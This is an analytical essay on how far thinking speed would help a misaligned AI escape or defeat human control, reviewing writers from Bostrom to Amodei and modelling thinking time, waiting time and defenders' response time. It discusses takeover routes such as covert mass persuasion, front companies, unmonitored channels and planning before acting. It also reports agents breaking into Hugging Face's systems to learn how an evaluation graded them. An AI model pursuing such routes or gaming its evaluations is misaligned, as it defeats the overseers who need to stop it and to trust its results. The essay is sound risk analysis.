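# Where fast thinking helps a misaligned AI, and where the slowness of the physical world removes the advantage

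## What thinking speed is, and when waiting cancels it

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Computers multiply numbers billions of times faster than a person does, and the fastest language models write text hundreds of times faster than a person speaks. An AI that also reasoned far faster than people could break into a computer network, or make a move in a military crisis, before anyone understood what was happening. Other actions depend on physical processes that fast thinking doesn't speed up. Cells take time to grow, factories take time to build, and ships take weeks to cross an ocean. How much speed helps a misaligned AI therefore depends on what it is trying to do and how soon someone can stop it.

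### Speed, copies, quality and preparation

The word "fast" covers several abilities that do not always occur together. Serial thinking speed is how fast one line of reasoning advances, each step building on the last, compared with a person. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a mind that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, also describes two other forms. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that divide up the work, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all.

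Parallel copies are many instances of one AI working at once. They increase output, which for much work is as useful as speed, but they do not shorten a chain of steps that must happen in order. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) gives the example of adding a column of numbers. For 1,024 numbers, one processor needs 1,023 additions in a row, but enough processors working together can add every pair at once, then every pair of partial sums, and have the total after ten rounds. Predicting the paths of three bodies that pull on one another cannot be split up this way, because each position depends on the one before. Computer scientists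 call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, and no number of processors can finish the job in less time than that path takes.

Quality of thought is separate from speed, and users can trade one for the other. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that ran about fifteen times faster. In a blog post that month, *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, Goedecke found Spark good enough for many tasks, but it was prone to get confused and to make mistakes in calling other software that the larger model never would. He judged that six times the speed isn't worth 20% more mistakes, since users spend most of their time handling the mistakes. This is one programmer's impression, not a measurement, though a smaller model would be expected to make more mistakes.

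Prepared reactions are fast responses that someone worked out beforehand and that an event triggers. A car's airbag control unit decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, and Sandberg points out that dedicated electronics could already do this in the early 1970s. The unit applies a rule that engineers developed over years, without reasoning about the crash itself. Japan's earthquake warning system works in much the same way, stopping trains before the shock wave arrives. Organisations also prepare reactions. *Superintelligence 5* observes that a shop assistant can stop a shoplifter as quickly as any individual could protect his own property, but the company did its thinking about staff and incentives months or years earlier. Serial speed helps with reasoning on the spot, in situations that nobody planned for. Where a rule already supplies the right response,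 a slow thinker who prepared can match a fast one who did not, and this holds for attackers as much as for defenders.

### How fast present models write

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and as a rule of thumb it averages three-quarters of an English word. People speak perhaps two or three words a second in conversation, and an adult reads silently at about four. These figures are rough, but the gap between models and people is large enough that precision does not matter much.

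According to Goedecke, in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran at about 65 tokens a second, or about 170 in its "fast mode", while GPT-5.3-Codex ran at 65 and Spark at more than 1,000. Later that month, Simon Willison (2026) recorded OpenAI's statement that Spark had passed 1,200. At standard settings, the leading models have hardly changed in speed since. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item on Claude Opus 5, gives 52.8 tokens a second. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra (Max), OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, at 71 in its analysis of the model and at 54 in another edition of its tables, so readings for one model can differ by a quarter or more.

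In August 2026, OpenAI began offering a small group of customers a fast mode of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard rate, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). Ultrafast runs the full model, unlike the earlier Spark, which was fast because it used a smaller one.

| Model and mode | Tokens per second | Words per second, roughly | Against speech (2.5 words/s) | Against silent reading (4 words/s) |
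|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 65 | 50 | 20 times | 12 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 170 | 130 | 50 times | 30 times |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 71 | 53 | 21 times | 13 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 560 | 225 times | 140 times |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | 750 | 300 times | 190 times |

Smaller models run faster still. Willison reports 17,000 tokens a second from a chip that the start-up Taalas built around Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The chip maker Cerebras claims more than 4,400 on the mid-sized GPT-OSS-120B, in an announcement cited by Nakamura (2026) in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots*.

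### Why neither clock rates nor tokens measure thinking

The popular method of comparing a chip's clock speed with the firing rate of synapses greatly overstates how fast AI thinks. Synapses in the brain typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, while a modern graphics chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, which would make AI at least ten million times faster than people. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post written when Nvidia's H100 was the newest machine learning chip, explains why most of those ticks don't translate into thinking speed. On the older A100, which runs at 1.41 billion ticks a second, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next level 200 to 350. With other overheads, the smallest possible matrix multiplication (the basic operation of a neural network) takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large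 enough to keep the chip properly busy takes about 100. A large language model runs about 200 of these larger multiplications in sequence, each needing the result of the last, so each token takes about 20 milliseconds, or 28 million ticks. That is 50 tokens a second.

The chip can serve many users within the same 20 milliseconds, so its total output can be very large even when each stream of text is slow. The post concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which models then thought faster than people. That conclusion relied on comparing 50 tokens a second with human reading speed, which seems to favor the human reader.

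Hardware has since passed the limit of 50. Writing for Cerebras, Er (2026) explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* that graphics chips spend most of their time moving a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, between separate memory and the processor. Cerebras makes each chip as large as a whole silicon wafer and keeps 44 gigabytes of memory on it, so the weights don't have to be moved. The objection to the shortcut still holds, because even at 750 tokens a second each token takes 1.3 milliseconds, which is more than a million ticks of a gigahertz clock.

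It is unclear how much further serial speed could increase. In the discussion under the clock-speed post, an engineer who works on such chips calculated that giving every connection in a model its own circuit would make it roughly a million times faster than the brain, but would need about 300,000 times more silicon than one H100. The poster replied that a slab of silicon that large could not keep a fast clock, because light takes too long to cross it. The engineer then proposed spreading the work over thousands of chips. Both calculations are rough. Still, Sandberg estimates that the switching speed of present computers is about five orders of magnitude below the hard physical limits for ordinary matter, so physics does not obviously forbid a model a thousand times faster than a person.

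Tokens per second come closer to thinking speed than clock ticks do, but models spend very different numbers of tokens on the same problem, and many reason at length before they begin to answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports a wait of 214 seconds before the first token of an answer, against a median of 16 for models in its price range. The model took 19.2 minutes per task on the firm's test suite, against a median of 12.6, although it wrote fewer tokens than the median model. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the documentation for Claude's accelerated setting, lists up to 2.5 times the output rate but says the gain does not apply to the time to the first token. Speech is also a poor measure of how quickly a person thinks, since a good chess player can see a winning move in less time than it takes to name it. To learn how many times faster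 a model thinks, one would have to give it and a person the same reasoning problem and time how long each takes to reach an answer of equal quality.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, publishes a "time horizon" for each. This is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It shows how much work a model can carry through without going wrong. Although it is given in hours, it doesn't measure the model's speed. A model with a ten-hour horizon might take twenty minutes or two days to do a job that would take a skilled person ten hours.

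### Thinking time, waiting time and the ceiling on speed

Suppose a task has a part that consists of thinking and a part that takes the same time whoever is thinking. Call the time a person would spend on the thinking part K, the thinking time. Call the rest W, the waiting time. An AI with speed factor s does the thinking part s times faster than a person. Then

total time = K/s + W

A person, with s = 1, needs K + W, so the AI is faster overall by a factor of (K + W)/(K/s + W). As s grows without limit, K/s approaches zero and the factor approaches its upper limit of (K + W)/W, or 1 + K/W.

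Take a project with 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting, 100 days in all for a person.

| Speed factor s | Thinking, days | Waiting, days | Total, days | Times faster overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 6 | 40 | 46 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 40 | 40.6 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 40 | 40.06 | 2.496 |

If a project takes 60 days of thinking at human speed and 40 days of waiting, faster thinking can speed it up by a factor of at most 1 + 60/40, or 2.5. Doubling the speed of thought saves 30 days, but going from ten times human speed to a thousand times saves less than six.

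This is a version of Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and concerns computers that share a job among many processors. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives the speedup as 1/((1 − F) + F/N), where F is the fraction of the job that can be shared and N is the number of processors. Replacing F with K/(K + W) and N with s makes the two formulas the same. The same work adds a term E for how efficiently AI agents coordinate, so that N becomes N × E. With its illustrative values for a code review, F = 0.8 and E = 0.8, five agents finish 2.5 times faster than one, while Amdahl's law without E gives 2.8. The maximum speedup is 5 in both cases, but poor coordination means more agents are needed to get close to it.

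Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, accept that faster thinking speeds up only part of the work. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, written to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the store and back and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, so the whole trip takes an hour and twelve minutes and is 2.5 times faster. Even an instantaneous car would make it only three times faster. In this analogy, the travel stands for thinking and the hour in the shop for everything that faster thinking can't speed up. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times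 faster. But they dispute that the hour in the shop is fixed, since a good enough thinker might find ways to need fewer experiments.

This limit already affects AI agents, which work through a task by issuing commands to other programs and reading the results. Er reports that Ultrafast mode, which writes up to 14 times faster, finished tasks from GDPval, a set of professional office jobs, only 5.6 times faster from start to end. If the full factor of 14 applied throughout, the formula implies that about 11% of the original time was waiting, and that faster writing alone could not speed up those tasks by more than about 8.7 times. The vendor ran the test itself, and because 14 is an "up to" figure, the waiting share may be smaller.

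Researchers with no commercial interest in speed have found that waiting takes up a larger share of running time. In *SPORK* (2026), agents spent 16% of their running time waiting for tools on a benchmark of customer-service databases, 19% on one that uses web search, and 37% on one that requires long browsing. Those shares limit the speedup from faster thinking to factors of about 6, 5 and 3. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports shares from 13% to 48%, depending on the task and on the software that drives the agent. The lowest ceiling comes from *AgentCgroup* (2026), where the model's reasoning took only 40 to 45% of the time to complete a coding task, so infinitely fast reasoning would have sped up those tasks by a factor of 1.8 at most.

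One should not read too much into that number, because most of the waiting in these studies is for other computers to start up, install packages, run tests or return web pages. Engineers can speed all of that up if it is worth the effort. On the database benchmark, the researchers set a simulated delay of two seconds. These waits last seconds or minutes, far less than the months a factory takes, but they show how quickly waiting comes to take up most of the time as thinking gets faster.

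Nakamura retells a similar debugging story in which the waits were somewhat harder to shorten. Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, used an AI to chase a fault in a graphics driver. The final fix changed one line, but finding it took 18 restarts of the machine and 24 patches that only collected more information. A model that wrote its patches instantly would still have had to wait through all 18 restarts, unless it was also clever enough to need fewer. According to Nakamura, the AI repeatedly declared the problem impossible, and Torvalds kept the search going.

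K and W should count only steps on the critical path. If a culture grows for a week while the planner thinks about something else for a week, the task takes one week, and faster thinking saves nothing. Some waits also have a minimum length that no engineering can reduce. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of the speed of light, so a message to the far side of the Earth and back takes nearly a fifth of a second, however fast the sender thinks. Sandberg notes that the response time of many physical devices also grows in proportion to their size, which is why fast control works best on small, nearby things.

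### Racing a response

How much faster the AI finishes than a person would is often beside the point. What matters to a misaligned AI is whether it finishes before anyone stops it. Let R be the response time, the time from the AI's first action until people, or their machines, stop it. The AI wins the race only if

K/s + W < R

Rearranged, the speed it needs is s > K/(R − W), provided that R is larger than W.

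Suppose the task requires 20 hours of human thinking and one hour of unavoidable waiting, and defenders need five hours to respond. That leaves four hours for thinking, so the AI must think more than five times as fast as a person to finish first. Thinking faster than a person does not change the outcome in two other cases. If the waiting alone takes five hours or more, the AI cannot finish first, however fast it thinks. If the thinking takes a person only three hours, the whole task takes four hours at human speed with one hour of waiting, so a human intruder with the same skill would also finish first.

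Between those extremes the required speed is very sensitive to the response. Keep K at 20 hours and W at one.

| Response time R, hours | Speed factor the AI must exceed |
|---|---|
| more than 21 | 1 or less (human speed is enough) |
| 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 40 |
| 1.1 | 200 |
| 1 or less | no speed is enough |

Cutting the defenders' response time from five hours to three doubles the speed the AI needs. Cutting it from two hours to an hour and a half doubles that speed again, though it saves only half an hour. The faster defenders already respond, the more they gain from responding a little faster, while defenders who take days gain almost nothing from saving an hour.

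The clock starts at the AI's first action, so K here covers only the thinking that comes after it. An AI that did 18 of its 20 hours of planning before acting would have two left and could finish in three hours at human speed, well within the five. Planning ahead helps the AI in the same way as thinking faster, and may be easier for a system that can plan unobserved. Defenders can prepare as well. An automatic shutdown that people designed months ahead can bring R down to seconds, provided that the attack is of a kind its designers had in mind. Otherwise, people have to reason on the spot, and the AI's serial speed matters again.

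The formulas treat K, W and R as fixed numbers, but all three vary in real conflicts. K depends on how well the AI reasons as well as on the task, since an AI that reasons worse than a person may need more thinking to reach the same result, and one that reasons better may need less. W falls if the AI can replace some experiments with thinking or find a quicker supplier. R depends on when someone notices, which a careful intruder will try to delay, and on whether the defenders have fast machines of their own. The quantities also affect each other, since a plan with long waits gives people more chances to discover it. How much they change is an empirical question, and the answer differs between a computer network, a stock exchange, a missile crisis and a laboratory.

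## The view that speed alone can be decisive

A fast enough AI wins any race in which the unavoidable waiting is shorter than the time people need to respond. Several writers on AI risk think that most of the races that matter meet this condition, or that the gap in speed will be so large that people hardly count as opponents. None of them claims that speed is all an AI would need, and they hold their views for quite different reasons.

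### Bostrom's falling teacup

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a person's brain detailed enough to think as that person would, running 10,000 times faster than the original. Milan reproduces the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*. The emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation would watch it fall towards the carpet "over the course of several hours", with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap before it landed. At a million times human speed, the emulation would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

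The arithmetic is roughly right. Four hours at 10,000 times human speed amount to about four and a half years without sleep, and an eight-hour day at a million times human speed to about 900 years. The teacup example overstates the time a little, since a cup falls from table height in about 0.4 seconds, which would be just over an hour for the emulation.

The weak point is the replacement cup. The emulation can order it before the first one lands, but if the shop takes two days to deliver, the emulation has to wait two days, which would feel like 55 years to a mind that fast. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that a fast mind might partly cope with the slowness of the world by being very tiny, or virtual, but neither would make the cup arrive sooner.

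### Critch's slow-motion film

The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the same idea to persuade people that AI could destroy humanity. Over about twelve years of making that case, he found that people asked for a single story of how it would happen, thought of a way to prevent that story, and went back to believing that there was no risk. So he now starts with the difference in speed. Transistors can fire about ten million times faster than brain cells, and to convey such a difference he plays a slow-motion film, shot as a train pulls into a station, in which the people hardly move.

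Critch then asks the listener to picture a year in which AI systems worldwide make "decisions and actions 10 million times faster than us", and so live through ten million years. People would seem almost stationary to them, like plants or rocks, and the machines could take them apart for fuel or carbon. Human civilisation shows little regard for plants, wildlife or insects, and Critch thinks a digital civilisation could quickly reach a point where no humans are left alive.

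Critch estimates that he has tried the comparison between humans and plants on about 30 people and shown the film to about half of them. He reports that all of them seemed more thoughtful after the comparison, and that those who saw the film seemed to spend considerably more time thinking up their own ways for things to go wrong. He judged the reactions himself and doesn't say how he decided who saw the film, so the trial is weak evidence that the film gets people thinking. It doesn't show whether their conclusions are right, and a commenter on his post worried that the film could mislead people by making them forget how slow physical processes are. Critch grants that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient, though he calls it "a big deal in a lot of scenarios".

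The figure of ten million rests on the misleading comparison of clock speeds with neurons. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI*, one contributor argues more cautiously that if chips are ten million times faster than the brain, an AI could still think 100 times faster than a person even if it were 100,000 times worse at doing work in parallel. The arithmetic is correct, but the 100,000 is a guess, and the fact that a language model takes millions of clock ticks per token suggests that the true loss could be much larger.

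The exact number may not matter much. One reader calculated from the camera's frame rate that the film slows people only about 26 times, and they already look nearly still.

But people who look motionless to a fast AI can still intervene. Suppose someone needs ten seconds to walk over and pull a plug. To an AI that thinks 26 times faster than a person, those ten seconds feel like four minutes, and at ten million times they feel like three years. In either case the AI has ten real seconds to stop the person, and the extra thinking doesn't help if nothing it controls can act in that time. Plants fail to stop us partly because they are slow, but also because they have no idea what we are doing, and speeding them up would not change that.

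### Yudkowsky on the returns on speed

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much speed would contribute to an intelligence explosion, in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still. He writes that time, as an economic resource, is "the ability for events to happen one after another". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and Intel does not hire twice as many researchers to bring out new chips twice as fast.

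Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so whatever a person does in a second takes at most about a hundred steps in a row. If people had held one continuous conversation for 150,000 years, with a remark every five seconds, it would contain about a trillion remarks. A processor from 2013 carries out a hundred times as many steps, one after another, in a day. Each of those steps is as simple as a multiplication, so the comparison doesn't measure the quality of the thinking.

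Yudkowsky considers the objection that fast thinking is useless without fast senses and hands. Particle physics and astronomy are already limited by access to accelerators and telescopes, and doubling the speed of every astronomer would "just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time". But most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, and he infers that most fields are limited by their researchers rather than their instruments. If instruments did become the limit, an AI would work on better ones. He concedes that building them takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, and that this delay could hold back an otherwise explosive process.

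He answers that concession by suggesting that an AI might find a shortcut. If it could work out how proteins fold by thought alone, it could email designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of which advertise a 72-hour turnaround, and use the products to build molecular machines. He asks readers to picture a "high-speed human civilization trapped in a box with slow Internet access", looking for the quickest way to get better tools. In a footnote, he imagines an AI that conquered the world in four days complaining that it spent 20,000 subjective years waiting for its proteins, which implies that it thinks about two million times as fast as we do.

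| Event | Real time | Felt at 100 times human speed | At 10,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person reacts | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 week | 2 years |
| Custom proteins arrive | 3 days | 10 months | 82 years | 8,200 years |
| A government responds | 1 month | 8 years | 820 years | 82,000 years |

The AI could do a great deal of planning while it waits for the proteins it ordered. Thinking faster would not shorten the three-day delivery, and someone at the laboratory might refuse the order.

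The argument that laboratories close at night supports only a limited speedup. If a laboratory uses its instruments for eight hours a day, researchers who never slept could use them three times as much. After that, the instruments limit the pace unless better thinking reduces the number of experiments needed. The proposed shortcut from protein folding to molecular nanotechnology has been partly tested since 2013. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction of single protein structures in 2020, after training on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. No superintelligence existed to exploit the result, so this is only weak evidence against the proposal.

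Yudkowsky puts less weight on speed than Critch's listeners might expect. He doubts that faster hardware will be "a key ongoing factor in an intelligence explosion", and expects better algorithms and the AI's spread onto more existing computers to matter more. He does think that some incredibly fast kind of thinking will probably arrive. He leaves open at what stage events will become too fast for governments, which react in weeks or months, and for individuals, who react in minutes or seconds.

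### Sandberg's cybernetic gap

Sandberg considers speed from the controller's side. A controller observes something and corrects it, but if the corrections come late, they respond to a situation that has already changed. This is why a slow helmsman steers too far one way and then too far the other. As the thing under control speeds up, a controller may manage for a while and then suddenly lose track completely, at which point its corrections can be worse than none.

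The same holds for organisations. An empire cannot hold together if a rebellious province can raise an army before the capital's troops arrive. Empires get around this by letting local governors act quickly, and large organisations likewise leave urgent decisions to faster units lower down. Computers add a new difficulty, because they speed up the things that people need to control without speeding up the people. People may then be unable to follow what a system is doing, or may follow it but fail to work out in time what to do.

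Competition makes matters worse because, where the fastest competitor takes everything, "being faster is more important than being good", as Sandberg writes, and competitors neglect quality and safety. He cites a model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Safety work slows each team down, and the result tends to be an unsafe AI. This argument is about rivals who can all move fast. It helps to explain why people might hand decisions to machines and drop the checks on them, but it doesn't show that a fast AI with a bad plan would beat slow people with a good one.

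How people can respond to a take-off, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, depends on its speed. Sandberg uses Bostrom's distinction between slow, medium and fast take-offs. In a slow take-off, society has time for considered decisions. In a medium one, it may only have time for prepared reactions, which Sandberg calls "cached" actions. In a fast one, events move too quickly for human decisions to matter, so the only safeguards left would be those already in place that work without anyone deciding to use them. Sandberg calls the difference in speed between computation and the control of it a cybernetic gap.

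This seems the most solid of the four accounts, because it holds at any speed factor at which the controller falls behind. But it concerns the speed of the whole process, and thinking is only one part of that. The rebels in the province win if they raise an army before the capital's troops arrive, even if they think slowly.

Sandberg describes other limits on the fast side besides the slowness of large devices. A very fast mind must often either wait for enough information to justify a decision or gamble. Governments can also impose speed limits, such as compulsory delays in trading.

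### From thinking faster to winning

Thinking faster is enough for the AI to win only if the action involves little waiting, people are the only defence, and nobody can undo the result. The four writers argue for some of these conditions and assume the rest.

Yudkowsky is the only one who argues at length that the waiting would be short, and his case depends on the shortcut to molecular machines. Critch assumes it would be short when he speeds up "decisions and actions" together, although fast transistors speed up only the decisions. He mentions the physical work only as a condition, saying that the machines could take people apart "if you could just get started building a human-disassembler". He allows the AI a full year, which is long enough for many physical projects, but people would have that year too. Bostrom describes how the world would look to a fast mind, but he doesn't claim in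 that passage that such a mind would win. Sandberg mostly discusses processes inside computers, where waits are short anyway. Kevin Kelly, a critic of fast take-off scenarios, denies that the waiting would be short, since he expects slower processes to hold up faster thinking almost at once.

Critch and Yudkowsky both assume that people are the only defence. In Critch's year of fast AI, all the fast machines are on one side, and Yudkowsky compares the AI's speed only with that of governments and individuals. But defenders can also have fast machines, and they can prepare. Plants, for example, have thorns and poisons that evolved long before any particular animal came along, and these work against animals that move far faster than the plant. Sandberg examines prepared defences and gives a reason to doubt them. An automatic safeguard stops the events its designers described but may let through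 anything else. These arguments from speed also don't settle whether people could trust other AI systems to guard them.

Critch's scenario ends in extinction, which nobody can undo, but he does not show that the AI could cause it before people had a chance to reverse its early moves. Yudkowsky doesn't address reversal when he discusses speed. Sandberg gives a partial argument, observing that fast choices can rule out later ones by releasing information or using up something irreplaceable. If people can reverse a move, for instance by restoring a computer from a backup, the AI has to keep winning until it has done something permanent.

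Few actions are both quick and permanent. Most things an AI could finish in seconds happen inside computers, where people can often repair the damage, while lasting control over the physical world is usually slow to gain. The argument from speed is strongest for exceptions such as publishing a secret or launching a missile.

### Does speed make any new attack possible?

The most persistent critic in the comments on Critch's post asked for one concrete attack that an AI could carry out because of its speed and that people could not. Without such an example, he argued, the film could make people more afraid but no better informed. Thinking faster would not make a drone fly faster, and flying faster would take far more energy.

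Another participant replied that a fast AI of human-level ability could talk to thousands of people at once and give each of them its full attention. It could research them online, call each with a different pretext, and hang up on anyone it failed to impress. That might be enough to organise some kind of revolution before anyone noticed the pattern. It would also make no careless mistakes, because it could consider every sentence from several angles and check its facts without delaying its answer. Others added that it could earn money from a thousand jobs at once, set up front companies, and hire people for tasks that needed a human body. One of them conceded that the AI would first need an unmonitored communication channel to do all this in secret.

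The critic accepted that this was a real advantage, but found that a revolt which ends the world was still too vague a plan and depended on too many people. Most of the advantage in this answer comes from holding many conversations at once, which parallel copies can do without extra speed. One mind thinking a thousand times faster than a person could perhaps handle a thousand calls by switching between them. A thousand copies thinking at human speed could handle them too, and companies already run language models this way. Speed by itself adds time for careful thought before each sentence, which may well make the AI more persuasive but doesn't shorten the conversation. As Sandberg points out, the slowest participant sets the pace of an interaction, so if a recruit needs a week to decide to join a revolt, the AI has to wait a week.

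Another reply named no attack. It compared the situation to a war, or a contest between two firms, in which one side gets only four days a year, which is about what a hundredfold difference in speed amounts to. Good secrecy would hardly make up for that. The comparison is fair for planning, but it treats the slow side as frozen for the other 361 days. A country whose generals could meet on only four days a year would still have soldiers, factories and standing orders all year. It would do badly when something happened that the orders didn't cover, and how badly would depend on how much the enemy could do before the next meeting.

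## The view that the physical world sets the pace, and the view between

Planning helps a fast mind little if the plans depend on facts that nobody has collected or machines that nobody has built. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *Thinkism*, argues that the world's hard problems mostly depend on such things, so a superhuman AI would change little overnight. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow change, but they attribute it more to firms, laws and habits than to laboratory work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees that most of these delays are real but still thinks that fast AI could do decades of scientific work in a few years.

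### Kelly on thinkism

Kelly criticizes a story much like Yudkowsky's shortcut to molecular machines. In the story, a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and has the proteins it needs two days later. Kelly supposes that the AI arrives in 2045, about when the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects explosive technological progress, and says that "not much" would happen the next day.

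He thinks the story confuses intelligence with work. He calls the belief that a smart enough mind can solve a problem just by thinking "thinkism." Nobody could learn how cells age by reading everything biologists have published, because the answer isn't there. Someone has to run experiments, build prototypes and watch them fail. Experiments on living things take at least days, and often months or years. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

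Kelly expects people to simulate cells one day, with simulations that run much faster than real cells live. But they would still have to check the simulation against the cell. If a model predicts the state of a cell culture after a month, confirming the prediction takes a month. A reader of his newsletter replied that experimenting on a good model is a kind of thinking, so the dispute is partly about how good such models can become.

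Kelly concedes that AI would speed up science, perhaps a great deal, and would ask questions that no person would ask. He denies only that the results would be instant. This limited claim doesn't support his advice that readers can relax, at least about a misaligned AI, because a three-day experiment may still finish before a government responds.

Kelly's rule that a test must keep pace with the thing tested also leads to a different conclusion for software, because an AI can often find out in seconds whether some code will break into a computer by running it on a copy of that computer. Kelly's examples are cancer, ageing, fusion and particle physics, which all involve slow or expensive physical experiments.

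### Narayanan and Kapoor on power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be as large as those of earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, but to take decades. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and society then adapts its workplaces and laws. Each stage can only go so fast, so a sudden improvement in the method does not bring an equally sudden change in the economy.

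Factories did not get large productivity gains from electricity until almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Replacing the old power source with an electric one achieved little. The gains came after owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also required new ways to hire, train and organise workers.

Learning in the real world can also be slow because mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, taught itself superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. That took more than two decades, because the developers had to expand testing cautiously to avoid injuring people.

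Narayanan still held this view in 2026. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he told Mounk that the many bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects would take decades to clear, "not months or years".

These are mainly arguments about economic change, and a misaligned AI might not wait for anyone to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, named after the essay, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to slowly adopt AI. In May 2026 they wrote that the danger from misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can absorb attacks. The 40 years that factories took to benefit from electricity are therefore weak evidence of how soon an AI could break into computers.

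Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about safety on the difference between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They see a danger that this growth will give AI systems more and more power, until people lose control. Many people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it has the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power through restricted access, monitoring, automatic shutdowns, and computer systems that are harder to break into.

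They restated the idea in a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Doubling its own speed would not give an AI a password or a security clearance. It might try to steal one, but whether it succeeded would depend on how well people had protected the password.

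In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that slowness is a real human limitation and helps explain why machines easily beat people at chess. But they think it is "irrelevant in most areas", because most work doesn't need fast reactions or long, fast calculations. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part, and people keep control of the whole. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters because a misaligned AI may need people to do its physical work. They made it in April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

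Narayanan and Kapoor's reactor example shows that prepared reactions can work well. But an intelligent attacker, unlike a reactor, would look for the one failure that the safety system overlooks and strike when the operators are asleep. A fast attacker could also make a task urgent that had never needed fast reactions before. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so they do not test the claim where opponents have the strongest reasons to move fast.

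In their 2025 guide, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that controlling AI without first giving it the right aims did not seem particularly hard. During 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which looks for a middle ground between treating such incidents as security failures and treating them as alignment failures.

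### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. The AI runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Amodei bases this range on how quickly the models of 2024 read and wrote, so it is open to the same doubt as other comparisons of writing speed with thinking speed.

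Amodei rejects two extreme views of what would follow. The first is that the AI would solve every scientific and practical problem within days. He objects that people and machines would still have to build hardware and run biological experiments, and that intelligence "isn’t magic fairy dust". The second is that a shortage of data or the slowness of society already holds progress back so much that more intelligence would add very little. He finds this just as implausible, because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much sooner, provided they could also direct work in the physical world.

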